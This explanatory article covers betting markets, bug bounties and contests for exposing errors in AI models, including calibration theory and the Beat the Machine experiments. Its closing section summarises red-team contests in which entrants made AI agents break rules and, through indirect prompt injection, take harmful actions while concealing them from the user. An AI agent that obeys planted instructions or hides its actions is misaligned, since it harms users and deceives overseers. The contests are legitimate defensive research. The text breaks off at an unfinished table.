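# Markets of adversarial bettors as a way to find exploitable errors in AI models

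## What it means to bet against a model

A market of adversarial bettors is a way to find errors in an AI model by having people or other programs bet against its outputs. It applies most directly to models that output probabilities, such as the chance that a borrower will default or that a scan shows a tumour. Developers usually test these models on cases with known answers and average the errors. The average can look fine even when the model fails badly on a small group of cases that nobody on the team thought to examine separately. In a betting market, anyone who thinks they have found such a group can bet against the model on those cases, and the market pays them if they are right.

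In a hypothetical example, a company uses a model to estimate the chance that each message is fraudulent. Messages in Portuguese from new accounts make up 5% of the traffic. The model gives them a 10% chance of fraud, but 30% of them are fraudulent. Its estimates for all other messages are right on average, so across all traffic its estimates are only one percentage point too low (5% of 20 points). Chance alone could produce a gap that small in a test set of a thousand messages.

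### Probability as a price

If a ticket pays $1 when a particular message turns out to be fraud and nothing otherwise, anyone who trusts the model's 10% should value it at 10 cents, because a thousand such tickets would pay out about $100. They should also be willing to buy or sell at that price. *The diachronic Bayesian* (2023) takes this reading of probability from the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti, who treated a forecaster's probability as the price at which he will both buy and sell the ticket. The forecaster has to do both because if he only had to sell, he could protect himself by naming a high price every time.

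A ticket costs p and pays x, where x = 1 if the message is fraud and x = 0 if not, so the buyer gains x − p. *Bayesian logistic betting strategy against probability forecasting* (Kumon, Li and colleagues, 2012) writes the gain on M tickets as M(x − p) and lets M be negative, which covers a bettor who thinks the price is too high and sells. If fraud occurs at rate q among the messages a bettor picks, the average gain per ticket bought is q − p.

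In the faulty group, a buyer pays 10 cents a ticket. Of every 100 tickets, 30 pay a dollar and the rest pay nothing, so she gains an average of 20 cents a ticket. About 500 of 10,000 messages belong to the group, so she spends about $50, collects about $150 and keeps about $100. Tickets on the other 9,500 messages return what they cost on average. A bettor who didn't know where the fault lay could buy a ticket on all 10,000 messages and still expect to gain $100, but her average gain would be only one cent a ticket, and her total would also include the random gains and losses on the other 9,500 tickets.

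*Hypothesis Testing with E-values* (Ramdas and Wang, 2025), a textbook on statistical testing, describes the same bet as a one-dollar contract. The bettor pays a dollar and proposes a payout for each possible outcome, and the forecaster accepts if the average payout, by the forecaster's own probabilities, is no more than a dollar. Ten tickets on a Portuguese message make such a contract. Together they pay $10 if the message is fraudulent, so they are worth $1 on average at the model's 10% and $3 at the true rate.

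The target model, whose errors the scheme is meant to find, supplies the prices. Because the model has no money, a sponsor, usually the developer or an auditor, funds the payments. A bettor is a person or program that gains by spotting the target model's errors. The resolver decides what the right answer was, which determines whom the sponsor pays. For the fraud model, the resolver might be an investigator who reads the messages, or simply the arrival of a complaint from the victim's bank.

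The mathematical theory uses fewer roles. Shafer (2023), in *Two ways game-theoretic probability can improve data analysis*, describes a game between Forecaster, who gives probabilities, Skeptic, who bets against them, and Reality, who announces what happened. The forecasts can come from a person or a neural network, and the same person can play both Forecaster and Skeptic, so a developer could bet on paper against her own model. The game assumes that Reality's announcements are always correct and free. For many questions people put to AI models, most of the expense is in getting a trustworthy answer, so the resolver needs a separate role.

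### Exploitable error and noise

Raising the score to 30% would correct the fault, but the model would still miss on every message in the group, since each one either is fraud or isn't. At the new price, a buyer gains 70 cents on each message that is fraud and loses 30 cents on each one that isn't. The buyer can't tell them apart beforehand, and so breaks even on average. The remaining error is noise, which nobody could have predicted from the available information. Exploitable error is the part that somebody can predict before the answer is known, so betting on it is profitable on average.

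A short calculation separates the two. Measure the model's error on a message by the squared gap between its score and the outcome. The average over a group where the model always gives p and the true rate is q is

average of (x − p)² = q(1 − q) + (q − p)²

The first term is noise, which no choice of p can reduce. The second is exploitable and equals the square of the bettor's average gain per ticket. In the faulty group, the terms are 0.21 and 0.04. Even here, where the model is at its worst, 84% of its squared error is noise, and a perfect repair would only lower the total from 0.25 to 0.21. A developer tracking squared error might therefore dismiss the fault, even though a bettor can buy tickets in this group for a third of their value.

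The distinction also explains why the bettor has to commit in advance. When a model correctly gives messages a 10% chance of being fraud, one in ten of them is fraud. Anyone who goes through the records afterwards can collect many of these, and each looks like a glaring miss, but together they are no evidence of a fault in the model. Ramdas and Wang similarly complain that reading a p-value, the standard measure of statistical significance, as a betting result amounts to picking the best bet in hindsight. A bettor who can name the group of messages beforehand, and supply a second model that does measurably better on it, has something much stronger, a certificate of sub-optimality.

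Real forecasters do make exploitable errors. Kumon and colleagues ran a betting strategy against the Japan Meteorological Agency's rain forecasts for Tokyo from 2009 to 2011. It rained on 24 of the 217 days with a 20% forecast, or 11.1%, and on 36 of the 40 days with an 80% forecast, or 90%. Because the forecasts leaned towards 50%, a bettor could have sold the 20-cent tickets at an average gain of about 9 cents and bought the 80-cent ones at a gain of 10. Some of this may come from how the researchers settled the bets. They counted a day as rainy only if a weather site recorded rain at 9:00 or 15:00, so a noon shower did not count. That could explain why it rained less often than forecast on 20% days, but hardly why it rained more often than forecast on 80% days. A more serious weakness is that the betting was hypothetical, and the researchers set the range of their strategy after seeing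 in the same data how far the forecasts leaned. The data do show the lean, but it is less clear what a bettor starting in January 2009 would have earned.

Whether an error is noise depends on what the bettor can see. Suppose one bettor can also see payment records, which split the Portuguese messages into a third with a fraud rate of 80% and two thirds with a rate of 5%. The average is still 30%, so the repaired model looks unbeatable to everyone else, but this bettor can buy 30-cent tickets worth 80 cents and sell 30-cent tickets worth 5. Against the original model, a bettor who sees only the scores can't tell which messages are in Portuguese. If a further 45% of the traffic is correctly scored at 10%, 10-cent tickets return 12 cents on average, so this bettor's edge is 2 cents instead of 20. In his account of testing, Shafer asks whether forecasts are good "relative to the knowledge and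 skill of whoever is doing the testing".

Whether a bettor can exploit an error depends partly on the bettor's computing power. If every fraudulent message carried a mark scrambled with a strong cipher, the data would contain a perfect predictor of fraud, but nobody without the key could profit from it. *Outcome Indistinguishability* (2020) formalizes this dependence on the tester. Its example is a medical board auditing a program that estimates patients' chances of surviving five years. The program passes if no test from a chosen set can tell real outcomes from outcomes drawn at random according to the program's predictions. The paper defines four levels of difficulty, according to what the board may see. At the lowest level the board sees only sampled patients and their outcomes, while at higher levels it may query the program about any patient. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts*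 (2022) describes the highest level, where testers can inspect the forecaster's implementation. A sponsor must likewise decide how much of the target model to show bettors.

These definitions are related to an older standard, calibration, which requires stated probabilities to match observed frequencies. For example, a tenth of the messages that score 10% should be fraud. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) notes that this guarantee holds only on average over the whole population. Multicalibration requires calibration within many groups at once. *Outcome Indistinguishability* proves that multicalibration is equivalent to passing one of the lower levels of the board's audit, for a matching set of tests. If the model is multicalibrated over a set of groups, a bettor who can pick cases only by group and score cannot expect to profit.

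A model that nobody can beat may still be a bad one. A model that gave every message the company's overall fraud rate would be calibrated but useless. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* also cites a 1998 result by Foster and Vohra, an algorithm whose forecasts are calibrated on any sequence of outcomes, even one chosen by an adversary who knows the algorithm. Such an algorithm can be calibrated without using any information about fraud. Bettors protect against such useless models when they can tell enough different groups apart, because multicalibration over a rich enough collection of groups, unlike calibration alone, implies accurate predictions.

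### Four ways to reward an adversary

Red-teaming is the most familiar approach. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) defines it as a structured effort to find flaws in a plan, organisation or technical system, often by dedicated teams that adopt an attacker's mindset. The adversary is a skilled person who is paid a salary or fee, and sometimes a prize for each flaw. The developer gets a list of failures and the inputs that produced them. A red-teamer working on the fraud model would write scam messages until some scored low. That proves the model can fail, but it gives little idea of how often it fails on the company's traffic, because she wrote the messages herself.

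A sponsor can instead scale the reward to the size of the model's error. The adversary is then usually one of many submitters, and a fraudulent message that the model scored at 2% earns more than one it scored at 40%. The developer receives a collection of confident mistakes with the right answers attached. But unless submitters also pay something for their misses, the scheme rewards noise as readily as exploitable error, because a lucky find in the well-scored traffic earns as much as a find from the Portuguese group.

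In a prediction market, the adversaries are traders, who bet against one another as well as against the model. The target model's score can serve as the opening price. A trader who knows about the Portuguese accounts buys at 10 cents and keeps buying as the price rises towards 30, after which the next person with the same idea can't profit from it. The developer gets a corrected probability that pools what the traders know. Some markets use a market scoring rule, which pays each trader according to how much their trade improved the forecast.

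Boosting, a standard machine learning technique, uses a training program as the adversary instead of people. The program searches labelled data for a simple rule that predicts the current model's mistakes, adds the rule to the model as a correction, and searches again. No money changes hands. The developer gets a corrected model straight away, whereas a red team would deliver a list of things to fix. But the program can find only patterns in the data it already has, so it can't use outside information such as a tip about a new scam in Lisbon.

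### Where the idea comes from

Philosophers and mathematicians first used bets to argue about what probabilities are. In an argument due to Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, a person whose degrees of belief break the rules of probability will accept a set of bets, called a Dutch book, that loses money whatever happens. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, someone who puts 51% on a statement and 51% on its negation will pay $1.02 for two tickets that together return exactly $1. The fraud model can lose without making this kind of mistake. Its 10% for fraud and 90% for no fraud add up to 100%, so no bettor can be certain of a profit. It loses because its probabilities don't match what happens in the world, so a bettor needs knowledge of the world to win.

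Statisticians made a tool of that second kind of loss. Ramdas and Wang trace its history from Jean Ville, who in 1939 designed betting strategies to test laws of probability, to the game-theoretic work of Vladimir Vovk and Glenn Shafer. *The Language of Betting as a Strategy for Statistical and Scientific Communication* (2019) explicitly treats a probability distribution as a collection of offers to sell any payoff for its expected value. A critic who buys one of these payoffs and wins big has evidence against the distribution.

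Software companies separately came up with the idea of paying strangers to find errors. *Bounties Mount for Bugs*, in Communications of the ACM, reports that in 1983 the startup Hunter & Ready offered a Volkswagen Beetle to anyone who found a bug in its operating system. According to the same article, firms paid $12 million in bounties in 2017 through HackerOne, a platform that runs bounty programmes for them.

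Proposals to extend bounties to AI followed. Amit Elazari Bar On, then a doctoral candidate in law at Berkeley, called for an "Algorithmic Bug Bounty" that would create a market for "bias bugs". Part of her case was legal. People who audited algorithms from outside, by scraping sites or setting up fake accounts, risked liability under US anti-hacking law, whereas bounty contracts had let security researchers do similar work with the company's permission. Rubinovitz (2018), in *Bias Bounty Programs as a Method of Combatting Bias in AI*, sketched how a company might run such a program, deciding what counted as bias according to its own values. Rubinovitz also expected many false reports. Bounties differ from bets in this respect, because a bounty hunter risks only time, while a bettor with a bad theory loses money.

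Rubinovitz also contributed to the 2020 report by Brundage and colleagues, which recommended that AI developers pilot bounties for bias and safety. The report left design questions open, including how much to pay for flaws of different severity and how to avoid perverse incentives. Twitter tried the idea in July 2021 with a one-off HackerOne challenge that offered rewards for identifying potential harms from its image-cropping algorithm. *Should Your Company Put a Bounty on Biased Algorithms?* (Halladay, 2022) describes the challenge as the first bias bounty.

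## Deciding which errors to pay for

In Twitter's image-cropping challenge, entrants wrote up whatever harm they thought they had found, and human judges decided which reports deserved a prize. *An Algorithmic Framework for Bias Bounties* (Globus-Harris, Kearns and Roth, 2022) points out that this took a lot of labour for an event that lasted a week. A scheme that pays bettors continuously needs a definition of error narrow enough for a program to check.

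The sponsor can pay for single failures, patterns of failure or wrong probabilities. A single failure might be one scam message that a fraud model gave a 2% chance of being a scam. A pattern is a group of messages on which the model does worse than it could. For wrong probabilities, the sponsor pays anyone who shows that a stated 10% is really 30%, even if the right number wouldn't have changed anyone's decision.

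### Patterns of failure

The natural standard for judging whether a model does worse than it could is the best model anybody could build from the same information. A model is Bayes optimal if, for every input, it gives the prediction with the lowest expected error. That prediction depends on which features the model receives and how the sponsor measures error. With squared error, the Bayes optimal fraud score is the true rate of fraud among messages with the same features. A Bayes optimal model still makes errors on individual messages, but all of them are noise.

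Globus-Harris and colleagues ask each bettor for a program g that selects a group of cases and a program h that makes predictions for that group. If h has a lower average error on the group than the target model, the pair (g, h) is a certificate of sub-optimality. The group's weight μ is its share of all cases, and the improvement Δ is the drop in average error within the group. In the certificate against the fraud model, g selects messages in Portuguese from new accounts and h always predicts 30%. The weight is 0.05 and the improvement is 0.25 − 0.21 = 0.04. Their product, 0.002, is how much the squared error across all traffic would fall if the developer used h for that group and changed nothing else.

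A model is Bayes optimal exactly when no such pair exists. If the model already gives the best prediction for every input, no rival can beat it on average over any group. If it doesn't, g can select the inputs where a better prediction exists, and h can supply those predictions. Globus-Harris and colleagues also prove an approximate version, in which a model is nearly Bayes optimal if no pair has a product μΔ above a tolerance ε. The product is therefore a sensible measure of a certificate's value.

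In a trial of the idea, 83 students at the University of Pennsylvania looked for faults in models trained on US census data. One team's first successful submission covered men, who made up 52% of the data. It cut the error rate for men from 28.7% to 17.3% and the overall rate by 5.9 percentage points. The team's fifteenth covered 0.09% of the data and cut the error rate there from 56% to 32%. This was the team's largest improvement within a group, but it lowered the overall rate by only 0.02 points. Those percentages would fit a group of 25 people, with errors falling from 14 to 8. The trial left out the safeguards against tuning submissions to the test data, so the improvement in this small group may not have been real.

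Asking for g guards against cherry-picking, because a rule has to work on cases the bettor hasn't seen. Asking for h keeps bettors from being paid for errors that no model could reduce. Globus-Harris and colleagues give the example of a bettor who correctly reports that an image classifier does badly on blurry images. If no model could do better on them, the developer has nothing to fix. The fraud model has the same problem after its repair. The Portuguese group, now correctly scored at 30%, has a squared error of 0.21, while a group correctly scored at 10% has 0.09. A bettor paid for pointing out high error could keep reporting the Portuguese group forever if they didn't have to supply a better h.

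The requirement shuts out some people, such as a customer-service worker in Lisbon who may know which messages the model gets wrong but not how to train a model. Globus-Harris and colleagues suggest software that takes a bettor's group and tries to train h automatically. This should be easy for simple faults, since the h that exposes the Portuguese fault is a single number.

Whether a certificate exists also depends on how the sponsor measures error. Suppose the model gives a fraud score of 10% to a group of messages of which 30% are fraudulent. The sponsor counts only wrong verdicts, and the verdict is "fraud" when the score is above 50%. Correcting the score to 30% would leave the verdict at "not fraud", which is wrong for 30% of the group. If the available features can't split the group further, no h does better and no certificate exists. But if the company sends every message scoring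 above 20% to an investigator, the incorrect score lets the whole group through unchecked.

### Wrong probabilities

The best reason to pay for wrong probabilities directly is that a developer rarely knows every threshold people will apply to its model's scores. Foster and Hart (2026), in *Proper Calibeating*, prove that calibration is equivalent to having no regret under every bounded utility function. Whatever their goals, people who take the best action according to calibrated forecasts could not have done better in the long run by responding to the same forecasts differently.

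The sponsor still has to base payments on groups of cases. Nobody can show that the right score for one message was 27%, because the message either is fraud or isn't. But *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* notes that when two forecasters give different numbers on many cases, at least one of them is wrong, and the outcomes can reveal this.

Which wrong probabilities bettors expose depends on what they can use to choose their bets. Each standard below limits what may determine M, the number of tickets a bettor buys on each message. A small example, separate from the main one, shows how the standards differ. Its messages come in four equally common kinds, and the table gives each kind's true fraud rate and its scores from four candidate models.

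| Kind of message | True rate | Model A | Model B | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portuguese, no link | 10% | 10% | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| Portuguese, link | 50% | 50% | 40% | 40% | 30% |
| English, no link | 30% | 10% | 30% | 20% | 30% |
| English, link | 30% | 50% | 40% | 40% | 30% |

The weakest standard is accuracy in expectation, which requires only that the average score match the overall fraud rate. All four models average 30%, so a bettor who has to buy the same number of tickets on every message breaks even against each model.

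Calibration protects against bettors who choose M using only the score. Model A is not calibrated. Its 10-cent tickets are worth 20 cents on average and its 50-cent tickets are worth 40, so a bettor can gain an average of 10 cents per ticket by buying the cheap ones and selling the expensive ones. Zhao and Ermon (2020), in *Right Decisions from Wrong Predictions*, prove the general link between calibration and such bets, allowing for a commission on each ticket. Bettors who see only the score can't profit as long as no score is off by more than the commission. A sponsor could therefore charge a commission to avoid paying for trivial errors.

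Multiaccuracy protects against bettors who see which group a message belongs to but not its score. It requires the average score to be right within every group on a list, here the two languages. Model A passes because its scores average 30% in both. Model B is calibrated but fails, because its scores on Portuguese messages average 25% and anyone who buys a ticket on all of those messages gains an average of 5 cents a ticket. So neither calibration nor multiaccuracy implies the other.

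Model C is both calibrated and multiaccurate, but it still loses to a bettor who can combine the score with the language. Portuguese messages with a score of 40% are fraudulent half the time, so 40-cent tickets on them are worth 50 cents. Multicalibration rules out this bet too, because it requires the scores to be calibrated within each language. If the list of groups includes the whole population, multicalibration therefore implies both calibration and multiaccuracy, each of which implies accuracy in expectation. Model D gives every message 30% and is multicalibrated over the two languages, so a bettor needs to notice the links to beat it.

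A model that withstands better-informed bettors is not always more accurate. Model B loses to someone who simply buys every Portuguese ticket, yet it has the smallest exploitable squared error of the four models, at 0.005 compared with 0.02 for Model D.

Outcome indistinguishability, the standard in which a medical board tries to tell real outcomes from simulated ones, fits the same scheme because every such test amounts to a bet. If a test would accept a message as real when labeled "fraud" but not when labeled "not fraud", the matching bettor buys a ticket on that message. If the test would accept only the "not fraud" label, the bettor sells one. The bettor's average gain equals the difference between how often the test accepts real records and how often it accepts simulated ones. Multicalibration corresponds to passing the board's audit when the board can see the predictions. *Outcome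 Indistinguishability* proves that passing corresponds only to multiaccuracy when the board can't see them.

Protecting against bettors who can also query the model or read its code requires a much larger model. To hold every bettor's edge below ε, the model in the paper's construction must grow in proportion to 1/ε² if bettors see at most past predictions, but exponentially in 1/ε² if they can send queries. Under plausible assumptions about computation, no construction can avoid faster-than-polynomial growth in the query case. The paper argues that auditors should have query access because it lets bettors find faults that records of past predictions would not reveal. *The Current State of AI Bias Bounties* (2025) reports that Twitter's entrants could query its model by submitting images and seeing the resulting heat maps, scores and crops. It also cites a researcher named Lopez, who complained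 that this allowed Twitter to claim transparency without giving access to the tool's inner workings.

The list of groups matters as much as the level of access. Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues (2026), in *Multigroup Fairness and Omniprediction*, describe a case in which no simple bettor can profit. In terms of fraud, suppose each message has ten yes-or-no features, each set by an independent coin flip, and is fraudulent exactly when an odd number of them are "yes". Anyone who looks at nine or fewer features finds a fraud rate of exactly one half. A model that always answers 50% is therefore multicalibrated over all groups defined by up to nine features, even though a program that counted the "yes" answers across all ten would never be wrong.

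They then alter the model so that it answers 100% for the fraudulent messages and still 50% for the rest. Its scores now average 75% when the true rate is 50%, so a bettor who sells every ticket gains 25 cents on each. Yet no rival that uses a single feature does better under any of a wide family of error measures, so a contest that only compared the target model with simple rivals would not reveal this fault. Letting h take the target model's own score as an input would reveal it, since h could turn every 50% into 0%.

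Faults that affect some groups more than others are fairly common in practice. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) reports that Meta's Llama 3 was calibrated only in English, while Aya, a model designed for many languages, was overconfident in all of them. A bettor could have sold tickets on Aya's confident answers in any language, but would have done better to avoid Llama 3's answers in English.

### When one failure is enough

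Weighting by frequency makes little sense for some failures. Suppose a chatbot gives working instructions for a nerve agent in response to one prompt in ten million. Even with the largest possible improvement, Δ = 1, the certificate's product is 0.0000001, a 20,000th of the product for the Portuguese fault, yet most people would consider the nerve-agent failure more serious. The weight is also misleading when somebody chooses the inputs deliberately. A scammer who finds one wording that scores 2% will send it to as many people as possible, and a message that was one in a million last month could be a tenth of the traffic this week.

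*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposed a contest for failures of this kind. Defenders would submit programs that label pictures as birds or bicycles, and attackers, with full access to the code, would look for any picture that a program confidently mislabelled. One such picture would defeat the program, however rare such pictures were. The first program to survive for 90 days would win half the prize money.

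The contest doesn't need to ask attackers for a g or an h because it has two other rules. A picture counts only if all the human judges agree on what it shows, which excludes blurry ones. A program may also decline to label any picture it flags as suspicious, so it always has a better option than a confident mistake. To stop programs from declining everything, the organisers require 80% accuracy on ordinary pictures. Dangerous answers from a chatbot are similar because the model could have refused. Fraud scores are different because a 10% score may be exactly right even for a message that turns out to be fraud, so paying for it as a single failure would mostly reward noise.

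### Turning free text into propositions

A language model that writes an essay or a diagnosis doesn't give odds that someone could bet against. It does assign probabilities to the next word, and *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) uses them to define a version of indistinguishability, in which a program reads a document and judges whether the text after a given point is real or generated by the model. But a bettor of this type profits only where the model's text differs from the text it learned from. If that text repeats a popular mistake about tax law, the bettor can't profit when the model repeats it too.

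To bet on truth, the sponsor needs a proposition about the text that will turn out true or false, such as "an expert will mark this answer wrong", and a probability to use as the price. The target model can state that probability itself, or a second program can predict it. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (2026) uses a separate predictor with Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba, on four sets of factual and exam questions. The predictor estimates the chance that an answer is not a hallucination, and the paper reports its calibration on the worst topic as well as the average across topics. Some versions also group answers by features of the model's written reasoning, so g can use more information than the question alone.

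The sponsor should fix the rule for settling the bet before anyone bets, because "wrong" is vague. For example, two tax advisers might mark each answer independently within a week, without knowing who bet on what, and the answer would count as wrong if both found an error that would change the amount owed. The rule also has to cover disagreement. Brown and colleagues throw out any picture on which the judges are not unanimous, and they let defenders appeal. A betting market can similarly refund the ticket when the advisers disagree, which makes the ticket's fair price the chance that the answer is wrong given that they agree. Refunds avoid settling bets on disputed judgments, but they also mean that nobody gets paid for finding errors on contested questions, which may be where users most need help. Questions that even experts can't settle need other methods.

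With free text, the sponsor also has to choose what kind of thing h is, a choice that was hidden in the fraud model. Suppose 40% of the model's answers about Portuguese tax are wrong, and the stated chance of error is 40%. A bettor who knows only the topic can't profit, even though the answers are bad. The sponsor pays for more accurate confidence if h is a better estimate of the chance of error, and for better answers if h is a different source of answers that the advisers mark wrong less often. A scheme that pays only for accurate confidence could produce a model that states its chance of error correctly but still gives many wrong answers.

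### Errors that nobody can certify

Globus-Harris and colleagues state that their certificates cover only faults that show up in the sponsor's own data. A fault can be missed if the data leaves out the people it affects. If the company gathered its labelled messages before it had any customers in Portugal, the Portuguese group has a weight of zero in the holdout set, the labelled data that the sponsor keeps back to check claims. No certificate for that group can then succeed, however bad the scores are.

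The other way is for the data to lack a feature. In the earlier example, one bettor used payment records to tell high-risk Portuguese messages from low-risk ones. If the company never stored those records, no g or h can use them, and a score of 30% is Bayes optimal for the features the company has. No bettor could earn anything by pointing out that the records are missing. Yet adding them would cut the squared error in the group from 0.21 to 0.085, which is about three times the improvement from correcting the score from 10% to 30%.

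If a bettor offers new data, the sponsor has nothing to check it against, and the bettor could have picked cases that suit the claim. Globus-Harris and colleagues leave this as an open problem, but they suggest that the sponsor collect better data on any group whose error stays high after many people have tried to reduce it. *Diversified Ensembling* (Globus-Harris, Harrison and colleagues, 2024) similarly treats large differences between groups in the best achievable error as a possible reason to gather more data or different features. Such groups are a reasonable place to look, but persistent error alone is weak evidence that better data would help, because a missing feature and images too blurry to classify can produce the same pattern in the existing data. The sponsor can tell them apart only by paying to collect the feature for a sample of cases and seeing whether the error falls.

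## Paying for each mistake found: scaled rewards, bounties and red-team contests

The simplest scheme pays bettors for each mistake they find. They don't have to describe a group of cases or train a rival model, so anyone who can recognise a wrong answer can take part. *Beat the Machine* (Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost, 2011) describes such a scheme, built to test a classifier that keeps advertisements off web pages containing hate speech.

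Fewer than 0.1% of web pages contain hate speech, so random checks rarely find a hateful page that the classifier missed. If it is right about 95% of both hateful and harmless pages, a reviewer would have to read about 20,000 random pages to find one that it missed. Those pages would also include about 1,000 harmless ones that it had wrongly flagged. Checking the pages where the classifier is least certain finds mistakes faster, but the firm already knows not to trust it there. The researchers wanted to find the mistakes it makes with confidence, which they call "unknown unknowns".

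### Four versions of Beat the Machine

In the first version, players recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, submitted the addresses of pages they expected the classifier to get wrong. They earned one cent for every five addresses and up to 50 cents for each confirmed mistake. The researchers recruited other people to judge the pages. Judging took from a few minutes to a few hours, so players couldn't tell whether they were doing well.

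The researchers then changed the software to show the classifier's verdict immediately and credit the player with provisional points, which turned into cash when a judge confirmed the mistake. Players could now search quickly, but they mostly submitted harmless pages that the classifier had flagged, while the researchers wanted hateful pages that it had passed. The harmless pages were much easier to find and paid the same. Some players also submitted random pages and insisted that the classifier was wrong about all of them.

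Splitting the game into two tasks, one for each kind of mistake, solved much of this problem. A player looking for hateful pages could no longer earn anything from harmless ones, and the software could immediately reject any page that the classifier had clearly flagged as hateful.

In the final version, the researchers also scaled the bonus to the classifier's confidence. A mistake with nearly 100% confidence paid the full 50 cents, and one with 75% confidence paid proportionally less. Players earned a little even when the classifier was right but not very confident, such as when it gave a hateful page a 60% chance of being hateful.

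The researchers tried this version on the hate-speech classifier and on another that detects adult content. For comparison, student interns inspected pages sampled in equal numbers from equal bands of the classifier's confidence scores. This stratified sampling finds more mistakes than plain random sampling because it includes more of the uncertain pages. On adult content, the classifier was wrong about more than 25% of the pages that players submitted and 16% of the sampled pages. On hate speech, the figures were 27% and 9%. In a quarter of the mistakes that players found, the classifier had rated the page harmless with 100% confidence, while most of the mistakes in the samples were on borderline pages.

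These percentages are based on the number of pages judged and don't include the time players spent searching. Players saw the classifier's verdict before submitting a page, so they could drop the pages it got right, whereas every sampled page was counted. The game finds three times as many mistakes per hate-speech page judged as sampling does, but the sponsor also has to pay the players.

Attenberg and colleagues also checked whether the mistakes players found formed patterns or were isolated oddities. They trained a new model on some of these mistakes to tell hateful pages from harmless ones, then tested it on the rest. It did fairly well, and better than a model trained and tested in the same way on the sampled pages. Each model did poorly on the other's pages, which suggests that the two methods find different kinds of mistakes.

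The researchers concluded that the classifier was failing systematically, but their test is weaker than it looks. In a collection of only mistakes, the right label is always the opposite of the classifier's verdict, so a new model could do well by learning to reverse the classifier. The poor results on the sampled pages count somewhat against this explanation, since a reversed classifier should be right about the mistakes there too. A better test would measure whether a model can tell the classifier's mistakes from the pages it got right, which a bettor needs to do to pick out a group in advance.

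A journal version of *Beat the Machine* followed in 2015. *Facility Locations Utility for Uncovering Classifier Overconfidence* (Maurer and Bennette, 2018) describes its payments as favouring confident mistakes from a variety of web addresses, which gave players a reason to try different kinds of page. In an interview with the NYU Center for Data Science, Ipeirotis described using the approach on a system for detecting misconduct in financial firms. The system's data contained only past cases, so his team asked financial analysts to think of kinds of misconduct that nobody had yet caught.

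Vandenhof and Law (2019), in *Contradict the Machine*, gave players more guidance by summarising a model's behaviour as simple rules and asking for examples that fit a rule but that the model got wrong. For the fraud model, a rule might be that messages without links are safe. A counterexample is more useful to the developer than an isolated mistake because the rule describes the cases where the model may be failing, although a single counterexample doesn't show how often the rule fails.

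### What a payment per miss rewards

Suppose the sponsor of the fraud model copies the final version and pays up to 50 cents for each confirmed miss. A score of 10% means the model is 90% confident that the message is legitimate, so the sponsor pays 45 cents if it turns out to be fraud. In the faulty Portuguese group, 30% of messages are fraudulent, so someone who submits them without reading them earns an average of 13.5 cents each. But even where the 10% score is accurate and only 10% of messages are fraudulent, blind submissions still earn an average of 4.5 cents each.

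These smaller payments can make up most of the bill. Suppose again that a further 45% of the traffic correctly gets a score of 10%. If someone goes through 10,000 messages and submits every one with that score, the sponsor pays $67.50 for 150 frauds in the faulty group and $202.50 for 450 frauds among the correctly scored messages. The developer receives 600 examples of missed fraud, but three quarters of them come from the correctly scored messages, where there is nothing to fix. A third of the misses in the faulty group would also have happened if the 10% had been right. Only $45 of the $270 therefore pays for exploitable error.

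Scaling the reward to the model's confidence helps when scores are extreme. A blind submission earns only about half a cent where a score of 1% is correct, but 12.5 cents where a score of 50% is correct, almost as much as in the faulty group. Players who know nothing about fraud therefore do best by submitting the messages the model is least certain about, the opposite of what the scaling was meant to encourage.

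Maurer and Bennette found a similar problem in automated searches for confident mistakes. They examined a scoring formula that other researchers had designed to reward such mistakes when they were spread widely across the data. On all four datasets, a search that checked the most uncertain cases scored higher than the search built for the formula. They also objected to counting every mistake above a fixed confidence as a discovery. Earlier work had usually set that threshold at 65%, and even a perfectly calibrated model would be wrong on 35% of the predictions it made with 65% confidence.

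In their own formula, a mistake made with confidence c earns log(1/(1 − c)), which is about 2.3 at 90% confidence and 4.6 at 99%. They then subtract the average distance between the test cases and the nearest mistake found so far, so a mistake in an unexplored part of the data adds more than one in a familiar part. This discourages collecting 150 versions of the same Portuguese fault. If the formula were used to pay people, it would still reward noise, because any positive payment for a mistake has a positive average value wherever the model is sometimes wrong.

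An entry fee fixes this. If submitting a message with a score of 10% costs 4.5 cents, blind submitters break even where the score is right and gain 9 cents per message in the faulty group. Each submission is then equivalent to 45% of the dollar ticket that the bettors bought earlier, at 45% of its price.

The fee doesn't stop someone who already knows which messages are fraudulent. Suppose an employee at the victims' bank reads complaints before the sponsor does. She can submit only the 450 frauds among the correctly scored messages and collect $202.50, or $182.25 after fees, without finding anything wrong with the model. To prevent this, the sponsor has to close submissions before anyone can know the outcome.

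*Beat the Machine* was less exposed to this problem because the information needed to label a web page is on the page itself. Attenberg and colleagues assume that nobody who has seen the page would dispute the right label. A player who reads the page has an advantage over the classifier, but a better classifier could have used the same words. Paying for each miss therefore suits tasks like this one better than fraud detection, where a fraudulent message can look identical to a legitimate one.

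### Bounties and contests for AI models

AI companies have mostly paid for mistakes through contests and bounties. Twitter's 2021 image-cropping challenge offered five prizes, totalling $7,000, for finding patterns of failure. The first prize of $3,500 went to Bogdan Kulynych, a doctoral student who showed that the cropping algorithm favoured faces that looked younger, slimmer and lighter-skinned. When OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, it asked users to report problematic answers and ran a feedback contest with prizes of up to $500 in credit for its paid services. It mostly collected single failures that people came across in ordinary use.

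Later contests were much larger and focused on deliberate attacks. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes one that the security company Gray Swan ran in March and April 2025, with sponsors including the UK AI Security Institute, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Entrants attacked AI agents, which are models that can take actions such as making purchases or looking up records. They tried to make the agents break their rules in simulated workplaces, such as a clinic whose agent must not reveal other patients' records. An automated judge assessed each attempt, and entrants could appeal to human experts. Entrants repeatedly got all 22 models to commit every type of misbehaviour the organisers had chosen.

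*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a second Gray Swan contest, this one on indirect prompt injection. In this kind of attack, the attacker plants instructions in material that an agent reads, such as an email or a web page. Entrants had to make the agent take a specific harmful action and, in most scenarios, keep any sign of it out of the agent's final reply to the user.

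| | *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* | Dziemian and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
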